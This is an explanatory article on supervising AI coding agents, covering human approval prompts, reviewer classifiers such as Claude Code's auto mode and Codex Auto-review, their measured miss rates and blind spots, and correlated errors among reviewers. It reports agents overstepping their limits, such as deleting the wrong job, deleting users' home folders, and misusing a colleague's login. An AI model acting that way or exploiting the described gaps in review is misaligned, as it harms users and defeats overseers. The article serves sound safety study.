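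| Task | Plan score | Succeeded without intervention | Readers who distrusted the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 2 | 0% | 11–20% |
| Paying a credit card debt | 3 | 78% | 11–21% |
| Booking a TV repair | 3 | 44% | 3–10% |

It was reasonable to trust the credit card plan, so its low calibration score partly reflects how the researchers defined a flawed plan. That doesn't explain the result for the currency plan. The user wanted two transactions, buying euros and selling dollars, and the plan put both into one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it always left one out. The tutorial had explained this rule, yet at least 80% of readers trusted the plan.

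The participants had compared the plan with the request, and it looked complete. The fault was in how the agent would turn the plan into actions, which nobody could see from the plan's wording. One participant wrote that the plans "look nice". A reader who checks a mistaken plan against the request and the agent's own reasoning will find, as the agent did, that all three agree.

Letting people edit the plans helped only a little. With editing, the currency task succeeded in 10–13% of cases instead of never. But people damaged the three sound plans while looking for faults, lowering the average score from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Editing also raised the mental demand they reported and lowered their confidence in the plan.

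Correcting the agent during execution worked somewhat better in one task. The plan for a trip to Japan was sound, but the agent then tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could intervene at that point, with a concrete itinerary to compare with the requested dates and places, success rose from 3–6% to 22–23%.

These participants were laypeople with small bonuses at stake, and a software engineer reading a plan for their own system would know more. A better test would also use errors whose effects are more certain. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compares interface features meant to make people think before they accept a plan. It uses four kinds of planted error: a missing step, an unnecessary step, a wrong step, and steps in a bad order. Some plans contain no error, so researchers can measure false blocks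 as well as misses.

In an experiment with twelve people, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a redesigned view of the agent's work helped them find errors faster, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. But when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the older view. The sample is tiny, but the effect makes sense, because the agent supplies the account of its own work, and a wrong action is easier to believe in when the account is clear.

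### How often an agent should stop

If people tire of prompts and can't tell much from a single command, an agent might do better to stop less often and show more work each time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treated when to stop as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise agents and saw a recurring pattern. The person looks at the result and, if something is wrong, goes back through the steps to find the first error, tells the agent how to fix it, and waits while the agent redoes everything from there.

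An agent that stops after every step wastes time on steps that went well, but if it stops only at the end, an early error spoils all the later work. An agent that gets each step right 87.5% of the time will complete eight steps without an error in only about 34% of attempts (0.875 to the eighth power is about 0.34).

The model calculates the expected time for each possible stopping point. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the agent will stop next after step j. In slightly simplified notation, the expected time still needed is:

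T(i, j) = c + P · V(j) + Σ Q(m) · [d(m) + f + r(m) + V(m − 1)]

Here c is the time the user needs to confirm the state at step j. P is the probability that all steps from i + 1 to j are right, the product of their individual success rates, and V(j) is the least expected time to finish the task from step j. The sum covers the cases in which something went wrong. Q(m) is the probability that step m is the first wrong one. If it is, the user spends d(m) inspecting steps until they reach it and f explaining the fix, the agent spends r(m) redoing the work from m to j, and the task continues from the last correct step, m − 1. A program works backwards from the end of the task and, for each i, picks the j with the smallest total. Stops are closer together where the agent is unreliable or redoing the work is slow, and further apart where confirming takes long.

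Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people and a simulated agent that made errors copied from real ones. The tasks were shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person did each task twice, once with the model's stops and once with a single check at the end. The stops cut the average time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them.

The gain depended on where the error was. The stops cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each confirmation was also 38% quicker, since the user had to think only about the most recent steps. The agent's own work took up 78% of the total time, so the stops helped largely by leaving the agent less to redo.

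This is a sensible way to place stops when an agent is filling a shopping cart, but the model leaves out what matters most for a production database, which is how much damage a wrong step does and whether it can be undone. The model measures only time and assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step. Deleting the only copy of the data takes a second and may be irreversible. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest compulsory stops before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

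The model also assumes that a user who checks a wrong state will recognise it as wrong, and after the check it treats all earlier steps as verified. In the paper's preliminary study, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. If users caught errors as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, most stops would take up time and leave the error in place, marked as verified. More stops might lower the catch rate further if fatigue caused the fall from 17% to 5%.

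What the user checks at each stop also matters. The most frequent error in the preliminary study was a mismatch between the agent's description and its action. For instance, the activity list gave July 4 as the start date of a trip, while the screen showed July 9. This is a slip, which the user can catch by comparing the list with the screen. If the agent had misunderstood which week the user wanted to travel, the list and the screen would have agreed, and the user could not have caught the error this way.

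### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have had people approve each other's actions for decades. Before a nurse gives certain drugs, a second nurse has to check the dose. The value of the check depends on what the second nurse knows beforehand. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second the answer: "This is 5 milligrams of morphine, can you check it?" In an independent check, the second nurse works from the patient's chart without hearing the first nurse's result, and then they compare results.

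ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* gives an example from chemotherapy. A pharmacist calculates the dose, prepares the syringe and compares it with the order. A nurse then recalculates the dose from the order and compares the result with the syringe. If the pharmacist misplaced a decimal point, the nurse's result will differ. The nurse would miss this error by only confirming the number on the label.

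In 2016, trained observers in a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these doses and set out each step. Nurses completed some kind of double-check on 93.5% of the 3,563, but only 36 of the checks (1% of those doses) were independent. In 3,296 cases, the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second nurse's check.

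A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' records with the patients' charts. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without a complete one. The rates are high because any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with a check (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). This is compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm, but a check this common should have a clearer benefit. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average. Across the hospital, this came to about 133 hours of nursing time a day, or roughly 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

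When the check was optional, nurses did one for about a quarter of the doses. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest. Nearly all of these checks were primed too. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help with a particular dose has a doubt about it, and the colleague looks harder. But the nurses chose which doses to check, so the difference may come from that choice rather than the check.

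With only 36 independent checks, the observers couldn't tell whether independence would have helped. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in March 2026, partly answers that question. In 41 simulations, pairs of nurses gave sets of medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes with an independent second check. A single check caught 66.3% of the errors and an independent double-check caught 77.7%, but the double-check took about five minutes longer per set.

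That is an improvement, but a smaller one than two checkers would achieve if their misses were unrelated. If each nurse misses 33.7% of errors, both would then miss only about 11%, and the pair would catch 89%. Some errors are presumably hard for everyone. Some nurses also relaxed because a colleague would check after them. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when they worked alone than as the first of two checkers, and the second check brought them no significant benefit. For experienced nurses, a second check raised the share of errors caught from 63.2% to 82.5%. The trial had no group with primed checks, so it can't separate the effect of independence from that of adding a second checker. Judging by the Sydney figures, a second checker alone seems to add little.

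Independent checks are also hard to keep up on a busy ward. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles. It points out that a completed form doesn't show how the nurses did the check.

### Working out the answer first

Most approval prompts for agents prime the reviewer by showing the command, often with the agent's reason for it, and asking whether it is right. For the review to be independent, the reviewer has to work from the user's request and the system itself to decide which objects the action should affect and what should be different afterwards, before seeing the agent's command. The reviewer then compares the command with those expectations.

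Grigorev stopped his first plan because it didn't fit what he expected, but he didn't form an expectation of his own before approving the destroy command. An approval prompt could require the reviewer to enter, before seeing the command, how many objects it should delete and which must remain. Unlike typing a branch's name to confirm its deletion, this would require the reviewer to get the answer from somewhere other than the command.

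The source of that answer matters as much as the order. A reviewer deciding which branches are safe to delete might check the dates of the last changes, apply the same eight-month rule as the agent, and independently choose report-v1. They would agree, but deleting the branch would still make the billing program fail that night. To catch this mistake, the reviewer has to look at something the agent didn't, such as the record of which programs read the branch. Similarly, a second nurse who recalculates a dose correctly will still get the wrong dose if the chart lists the wrong weight.

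Such a review repeats part of the agent's work, and nobody will do it for hundreds of commands a day. It makes sense for the few actions that are hard to reverse or affect other people's systems, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production themselves. If they do so by reading one more prompt at the end of a long session, the 5% catch rate is the relevant estimate. Users who first write down what the change should delete are more likely to catch a mistake, though the closest test of that method so far involved nurses and syringes rather than software.

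## A second model that reviews each action

A model can review every command an agent proposes, including the hundreds that no person has time to check properly, and it doesn't tire. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people blocked fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, while the automated reviewer's block rate stayed flat. But a model that reads every command may still lack the information it needs to recognize that one is harmful.

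Claude Code and Codex both offer such a reviewer, called auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as a preview on 24 March, four weeks after Grigorev lost his database, and OpenAI released Auto-review about a month later. Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code.

### Which actions auto mode reviews

Most actions never reach the second model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code sorts them:

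1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching for text, run at once. So do commands that match a rule the user has written, but in auto mode Claude Code suspends the broadest of these rules, such as one that allows every Python script.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once. Reviewing them would slow down routine coding, and the user can inspect them later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
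3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to external services and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model is instructed to err on the side of blocking the action, and it outputs only yes (block) or no (allow). If the output is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the model gets the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and the second output determines whether the action is blocked. Most actions pass the first stage, so Claude Code uses the slower reasoning only for those the first stage flags.

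At both stages the classifier checks the action against a list of block rules, then a list of exceptions, then what the user has authorised. It has to judge what a command does as well as how it is worded. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script itself, which a person can't do from a prompt that shows only "python3 setup.py".

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

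Anthropic tuned the classifier for two kinds of agent error. In overeager behaviour, the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a password it found. In what Anthropic calls an honest mistake, the agent misjudges how much its action will affect, perhaps because it thinks a shared branch is its own. Both are mistakes in Reason's sense, since the agent does what it meant to do but is wrong about what the user wants in the first case and about the system in the second.

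### What the reviewer sees

Claude Code shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but removes the agent's own messages so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision with a claim like "this branch is definitely mine". In Grigorev's case, the classifier would have had to judge the destroy command without seeing the argument that persuaded him.

Claude Code also hides the results of the agent's commands from the classifier, mainly because outsiders can plant text in the files and web pages that an agent reads. When Anthropic tried including both the agent's messages and the results, the classifier did worse on a set of real overeager actions. When Anthropic showed it only the commands, the classifier missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

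The results that Claude Code removes also contain facts that the classifier needs to judge some actions. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent issues a command to cancel job abc123 on a shared computing cluster. The agent may have found that ID in a list of the user's jobs, or it may have invented it. The classifier can't tell which happened without the results, because the command looks the same in both cases.

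The classifier can still stop a wrong choice by blocking whatever the user didn't specify. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent with this same request picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block that without finding out whose job it is, because the user never named the job and it might belong to someone else. For the same reason, it also blocks the agent that looked the job up correctly.

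The classifier would probably also block the deletion of the branch report-v1, because a request to tidy up old branches doesn't authorise deleting them in bulk. It wouldn't need any information about the billing program to do this. But the user may not know about the billing program either. If they reply "yes, delete report-v1", they have authorised the deletion by name, and the billing program still fails that night.

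Grigorev's command would now meet a similar obstacle. Anthropic's current documentation lists `terraform destroy` among the commands the classifier blocks by default. According to the documentation, the classifier also treats a condition such as "wait until I review" as a reason to block, which would cover his request to see a list first. If he had replied by telling the agent to run `terraform destroy` on the duplicates, though, the classifier might well have accepted this as consent.

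Since the launch, Anthropic has given the classifier some facts about the system. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself runs `git status` to check for changes the user hasn't committed to version control, and shows the classifier whether there are any. Before the agent sends code to a repository, Claude Code checks whether the repository is public or private, since code that belongs in a private repository may not belong in a public one.

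Claude Code collects these facts directly from the system, without relying on the agent's account. An agent may believe that a folder contains nothing worth keeping, but if `git status` lists forty changed files, the classifier has evidence against that belief. Adding these facts seems to help. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic harmful actions into real coding sessions, the classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly with facts of this kind, it missed 7%. The inserted actions were more malicious than a mistaken agent's would be, so the improvement is more informative than the rates themselves.

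Companies can give the classifier further facts by attaching a small program to Claude Code that runs after a command and adds a note. For example, the program could run whenever the agent lists branches and note which other software reads each one. The classifier would then have information about the billing program even if neither the agent nor the user had thought of it. However, someone has to anticipate that the classifier will need this information and keep it up to date.

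By contrast, the reviewer described in OpenAI's *Auto-review* sees the agent's visible messages and the relevant command results as well as the user's messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, so it could look up who owns job abc123, but OpenAI notes that it rarely does. Its evidence is therefore mostly what the agent has already seen, plus the agent's commentary on it.

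Ideally, a reviewer checking for mistaken intentions would see the evidence without the agent's commentary, along with some evidence the agent never looked at. Neither product quite does this, since Auto mode removes nearly all the evidence along with the commentary and Auto-review keeps both. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests another approach, in which the reviewer sees what a command actually changed before the change becomes final.

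### How often the reviewers are wrong

Anthropic published its first results in March 2026. The full classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real actions by agents that Anthropic employees were using. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions.

The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks but also lets through some harmful actions that the first stage had flagged.

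The miss rate is much less certain than the false-block rate. Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. If an agent deleted a branch and nobody connected the deletion with a program that failed later, the set would not include it. Anthropic gives no separate figure for honest mistakes about the system, which are probably harder to notice.

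In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the agent was about to do something dangerous, such as overwriting a branch's history or deleting something, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, meaning a proposed set of code changes), the classifier took this to cover overwriting the history. In other cases, it took the user's earlier approval of a similar action to cover the new one. The classifier misread what the user wanted in the same way the agent had, even though it saw only the user's words and not the agent's reasoning.

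Anthropic wrote in March that it had tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions but had found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The current rules are nevertheless strict. The user has to name both the action and the thing that makes it dangerous, such as the particular branch, so saying "you can force-push" is not enough. Each approval normally covers one action.

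OpenAI's Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, which by default allows changes only inside the project folder and blocks access to the network. Its reviewer, Auto-review, judges only the actions that need to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay in the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713 and denies 7. After four of the denials the agent finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops to ask the user.

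According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the reviewer allows low-risk and medium-risk actions, blocks critical ones, and allows high-risk actions only with sufficient authorisation from the user. That last condition requires the same judgment about consent that causes trouble for auto mode.

| | Auto mode, March 2026 | Auto-review, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Thinking, at low reasoning effort |
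| What it reviews | Actions not exempted as read-only, pre-approved or project edits | Actions that need to leave the sandbox |
| Blocks in ordinary use | 0.4% of harmless actions | 0.9% of reviewed actions, 0.07% of all actions |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real ones | 9.7% of synthetic ones |

The last row doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases because OpenAI's own traffic contained too few dangerous actions, and a case written to be dangerous may be easier to recognise than one that arose by accident. The figures for false blocks aren't equivalent either. OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions that users had approved, which indicates its rate of false blocks only if the users were right.

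The sandbox blocks some actions that auto mode relies on its classifier to catch. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' home folders, which hold their personal files. According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), the model tried to create a temporary folder by redirecting the variable that points to the home folder, and deleted the real home folder by mistake. This happened most often when the user had turned off the sandbox and Auto-review. With the default sandbox on, Codex could not have written to the home folder outside the project, even if the model was wrong about the variable. The sandbox doesn't prevent such deletions inside the project folder, and Auto-review doesn't check actions there.

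### A stress test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode within two weeks of its launch, using requests that leave something important unsaid. The benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts from four families of operations tasks. Each prompt makes clear what kind of action the user wants but is vague about which objects it covers, how much damage an error could do or how risky the setting is. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared each with the known correct answer.

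Auto mode let through 81.0% of the harmful actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. But even among the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

The file edits mattered most when the task was to clean up old build products, where auto mode missed 92.9% of the harmful actions. The agents expected a command-line tool that wasn't available, so they edited the files where the system kept its records. Anthropic exempts project edits because the user can review them in version control. That reason is good for source code but weaker for a file that other software uses to determine what exists, such as Terraform's state file.

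The two evaluations used very different actions, which may explain why these figures are so far from Anthropic's 17% and 0.4%. The published rates imply that about 142 of the 253 actions, or 56%, were harmful, whereas harmful actions are rare in ordinary work. That difference alone wouldn't change the miss rate, which counts only harmful actions, but the kind of harm also differed. A person had noticed something wrong with each of Anthropic's 52 actions. In AmPermBench, an agent may delete one branch too many after a request that never said which branches to delete. The classifier sees that vague request and a command that looks like a reasonable response to it, but not the list of branches the agent chose from.

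The false blocks have a similar explanation. Most actions in an ordinary session are plainly safe, such as running the tests, and a reviewer can approve thousands of them without error. The harmless actions in AmPermBench resemble the harmful ones. Ji, Li and colleagues attribute their result to the different workload and don't regard it as contradicting Anthropic's. The 0.4% figure is the better estimate of how often auto mode will interrupt a normal day's work, while the stress test better represents an agent that has picked the wrong target after a vague request.

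Anthropic has changed the classifier since April. It now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. One rule blocks the agent from deleting a database or other resource holding data if the agent didn't create it in the session and the user didn't name it. Another lets the agent delete exactly the jobs it created. Both rules address the kind of ambiguity found in AmPermBench, so the miss rate on reviewed actions may well have fallen. File edits are still exempt from review, except on a list of protected paths. *Shall We Approve?*, which ran auto mode in version 2.1.288 of Claude Code, also found that these edits skipped the classifier.

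### Harm in real sessions

A reviewer model can miss many harmful actions in a test and still do better than the people it replaces. The most direct evidence is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, where serious, unrequested harm was less common with auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%).

"Serious" meant at least 7 on a 0-to-10 harm scale, where 7 is something like deleting rows from a production database. Anthropic found a gap in the same direction at every level of severity.

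The size of the gap is hard to interpret because of how the sessions were selected. They came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and the percentages don't show how often harm occurs in unflagged sessions. The percentages could also differ because of what gets flagged. If the safety systems flag a session for a dangerous attempt that auto mode then blocks, that session counts toward the auto mode total but not as a harmful one, which lowers the percentage. Auto mode was also still optional in May and June, so the people who chose it may have differed from those who didn't.

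The comparison is still useful evidence that replacing people with a classifier doesn't make things much worse, but it doesn't compare auto mode with someone who reviews carefully. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for users who carefully check every action.

### When a check is worth its cost

Whether to add a reviewer depends on how much harm it prevents and how much trouble it causes. Let b be the share of actions that are harmful and m the reviewer's miss rate. The reviewer then stops a share b(1 − m) of all actions because they are harmful, and each of these would have caused an average loss L. Let f be the false-block rate and d the cost of one false block. The harmless actions make up a share 1 − b, so false blocks cost (1 − b)fd per action on average. If each check also costs c, the reviewer pays for itself when

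b(1 − m)L > (1 − b)fd + c

Suppose, for illustration, that 0.1% of 10,000 actions are harmful, which makes 10 harmful actions and 9,990 harmless ones. At Anthropic's March rates, the classifier stops about 8 of the harmful actions and lets about 2 through. It also blocks about 40 harmless actions, so only about one in six of the actions it blocks is harmful.

A false block in auto mode usually does little harm, because the agent tries another way. Suppose each false block costs 10 cents and each check costs 0.2 cents. The 40 false blocks then cost $4 and the 10,000 checks cost $20. The classifier saves money if a harmful action costs more than about $3 on average, which any loss of real data would.

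The result changes if a person reviews each action. At five seconds per prompt and $72 an hour, each check costs 10 cents and 10,000 checks cost $1,000. A person who missed 86.4% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, would stop between one and two of the 10 on average. Even if they never blocked a safe action, the review would save money only if each harmful action cost more than about $735. The same person's time is much better spent reading a handful of production changes, since a larger share of those actions is dangerous and each error costs more.

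The least certain number in the formula is b. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) cut off 100 real coding sessions partway and had a model take over as the user, steering each session towards a situation that might tempt the agent to overstep. In one, the agent's login failed while a colleague's login details lay in a nearby file. In another, the agent needed to change a locked file. In the third, the user only asked questions and never requested a change. The judges then checked whether the agent did something it shouldn't have.

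The agents did so in 1% to 94% of sessions, depending on the situation and the model. They misused the colleague's login in only 1% to 6%. Most of this behaviour was mild, with average scores of about 1.5 on a 10-point scale of overeagerness, so these percentages are not values of b. But they show that a rate measured in one kind of work may be useless for another. In the example above, for the same 40 false blocks, the classifier would stop fewer than one harmful action if b were 0.01% and 83 if b were 1%.

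The formula also shows what the second stage of auto mode's classifier is worth. With only the first stage, the classifier would stop about one more harmful action in 10,000 and make about 810 more false blocks. That trade pays only if a harmful action costs roughly 780 times as much as a false block. At 10 cents a block this is just $78, which would seem to favour the first stage alone. But a session with so many false blocks would reach the limit of twenty after about 235 actions, and Claude Code would start prompting the user again. A false block would then cost a person's attention, and the fatigue that auto mode was meant to prevent would return. (The difference in misses also rests on about five of the 52 test actions.)

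A check can be clearly worth running and still leave too much risk. Among the actions that the classifier reviewed in AmPermBench, it stopped about 27 harmful ones and blocked 22 harmless ones. Ignoring the resources the checks use, this is worthwhile even if a harmful action does no more damage than a false block. But the classifier still let through seven in ten of the harmful actions it reviewed. The expected loss that remains after the check is bmL per action. In the example with 10 harmful actions, about two get through, so if each would destroy data worth $100,000, the expected loss is still about $170,000.

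Using a single L also assumes that the reviewer misses less and more damaging errors equally often, which may not be true. A command that deletes a whole production system looks alarming, but deleting one branch that a billing program needs looks like routine cleanup, so the reviewer may be more likely to miss it.

### Keeping the estimate of risk apart from the costs

A reviewer should block an action when allowing it would cause a greater expected loss than blocking it. If the action has a probability p of being harmful, the expected loss is pL from allowing it and (1 − p)d from blocking it, where L is the loss from a harmful action and d is the loss from blocking a harmless one. The reviewer should therefore block when p is greater than d / (L + d). If L is ten times d, this threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

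Changing how bad each kind of error is should move the threshold but not p, because it doesn't affect how likely the action is to be harmful. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep p separate from the threshold. They asked four models to estimate the probability that each of 720 proposed code changes would fail automated tests, and to decide whether to accept it. Half of the changes had failed. In one version of the prompt, the two kinds of error were equally bad. In the other, accepting a bad change was ten times as bad as rejecting a good one. The prompts were otherwise identical.

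The models' reported probabilities differed by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average between the two versions. Some of this was ordinary variation, because the models also gave different answers when the same prompt was repeated. After subtracting that variation, Kudum and colleagues found a remaining effect of 2 to 7 points, which was clear for three of the four models. Mistral-medium-3.5 sometimes copied its estimate from the threshold printed in the prompt.

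Three of the four models reported lower risks, on average, when the prompt gave a higher cost for errors. A user who warns the reviewer that the stakes are high could therefore get a lower estimate of the danger. With the tenfold cost in the prompt, all four models made decisions that cost more than rejecting every change would have.

Kudum and colleagues then used ordinary code to apply the 9% threshold to the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt. This reduced the losses for all four models, but not below the losses from rejecting every change. The code accepted at most 2.25% of the changes. The models' estimates weren't accurate enough to identify changes that were safe enough to accept under that threshold.

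The experiment used equal numbers of good and bad code changes, judged by whether the code failed its tests, and the reviewer couldn't look anything up, so its rates don't apply to deletions in a live system. A company could still use the experiment's design by asking the reviewing model only how likely an action is to be harmful, and having code apply a much lower threshold for production than for a test folder. It could then change the threshold without affecting the estimates, and check the estimates against what later happened.

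When the threshold is low, a reviewer needs strong evidence to approve an action. If a harmful action is a thousand times as bad as a false block, the threshold is about 0.1%, the same as the average risk in the worked example. A reviewer that knows nothing specific about an action would have to block it, and so would one that has read only the command to delete report-v1. To approve the deletion, the reviewer would need evidence that deleting this branch is safer than the average action, such as a current record showing that no program reads it.

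## Whether a second judge makes the same mistakes

A second judge helps only where the first one is wrong and the second is right. Neither judge's error rate shows how often that will happen. Two judges that are each right 90% of the time might together miss almost nothing, or they might both miss the same 10%.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority's output. If three versions fail independently, each on one input in a thousand, the majority will be wrong on about three inputs in a million. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using two separately developed programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310.

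*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment, and the tests differed between programs so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 output values with those of a heavily tested reference program.

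Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. A shared classroom doesn't explain these joint failures, because the common faults found in a preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities.

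Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. More than one programmer checked for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180 when testing whether three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same error. When they asked the programmers which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Another possibility they mention is that compilers and tests remove the unusual errors and leave the common ones.

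Two judges who never communicate can still make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict, because they find the same questions hard. Suppose both judges answer the same 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly and each tosses a coin on the other 200. Each gets about 100 wrong, or 10%. Both coins come up wrong on about a quarter of the 200 hard questions, so both judges are wrong on about 50. If each judge's errors were spread at random over all 1,000 questions, both would be wrong on only about 10.

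People and models can also make mistakes on the same cases. Anthropic's classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands shown to its 1,053 testers. The testers caught 6 of these, but would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's.

The main critics of the 1986 experiment were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to develop N-version programming, and his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had measured a casual classroom exercise, and that programmers with stricter development rules and better testing would have removed most of the faults in time. In UCLA's own experiment with six versions, only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

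Knight and Leveson answered their critics around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, less often than those in any UCLA experiment with a published failure rate. They also pointed out that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because two programs can fail on the same input through different faults. The UCLA group had not published how often its versions failed together. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics had collected the same kind of data on twenty other programs and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

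The reply settles whether these programs failed independently, though all of them were small and written by students. Redundancy still helped, and Knight and Leveson never said it was useless. In groups of three versions, a majority failed on about 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the majority would have failed on only about 0.0001% of inputs, less than a thirtieth of the actual rate.

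In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They combined five agents, including Claude Code and Codex, with 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the screening. Two or more of these failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. The dominant error was in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

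Majority voting among three of these programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Much of that gain probably came from outvoting one program that accounted for more than half of all failures. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two members shared the error.

### What correlation costs

Let p be the share of cases that the first judge gets wrong, q the share that the second gets wrong, and r the correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, r is 0. If the judges err on exactly the same cases, r is 1. The chance that both are wrong is

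P(both wrong) = pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

The term pq is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest is the excess. The square root is the product of the two standard deviations when an error counts as 1 and a correct judgment as 0.

With p = q = 10%, the square root is 0.09. Both judges are wrong in 1% of cases if r = 0, and in 1% + 4.5% = 5.5% if r = 0.5. Since the first judge errs in 10% of cases, the second misses 10% of those errors when r = 0 and 55% when r = 0.5, although it gets 90% of all cases right either way. In the example with the coins, r is 0.44.

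An r near 0.5 is not extreme. In the hospital trial of independent double-checks, one nurse working alone missed 33.7% of errors and a pair missed 22.3%, which implies an r of about 0.49 if each nurse in a pair missed as many errors as a nurse working alone.

Adding more judges of the same kind soon adds little information. *Hidden Clones* (2026) uses a standard formula from survey statistics, in which n judges with correlation r carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. If r = 0.5, ten judges carry as much information as about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that figure above two.

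The arithmetic also shows why a published miss rate can be misleading. A company may test a reviewer on planted errors, or on another agent's errors, and find that it misses 10%. The relevant figure is its miss rate on this agent's errors, which could be 55% in the example.

### How alike the errors of language models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Models choosing at random among the three wrong options would have agreed a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

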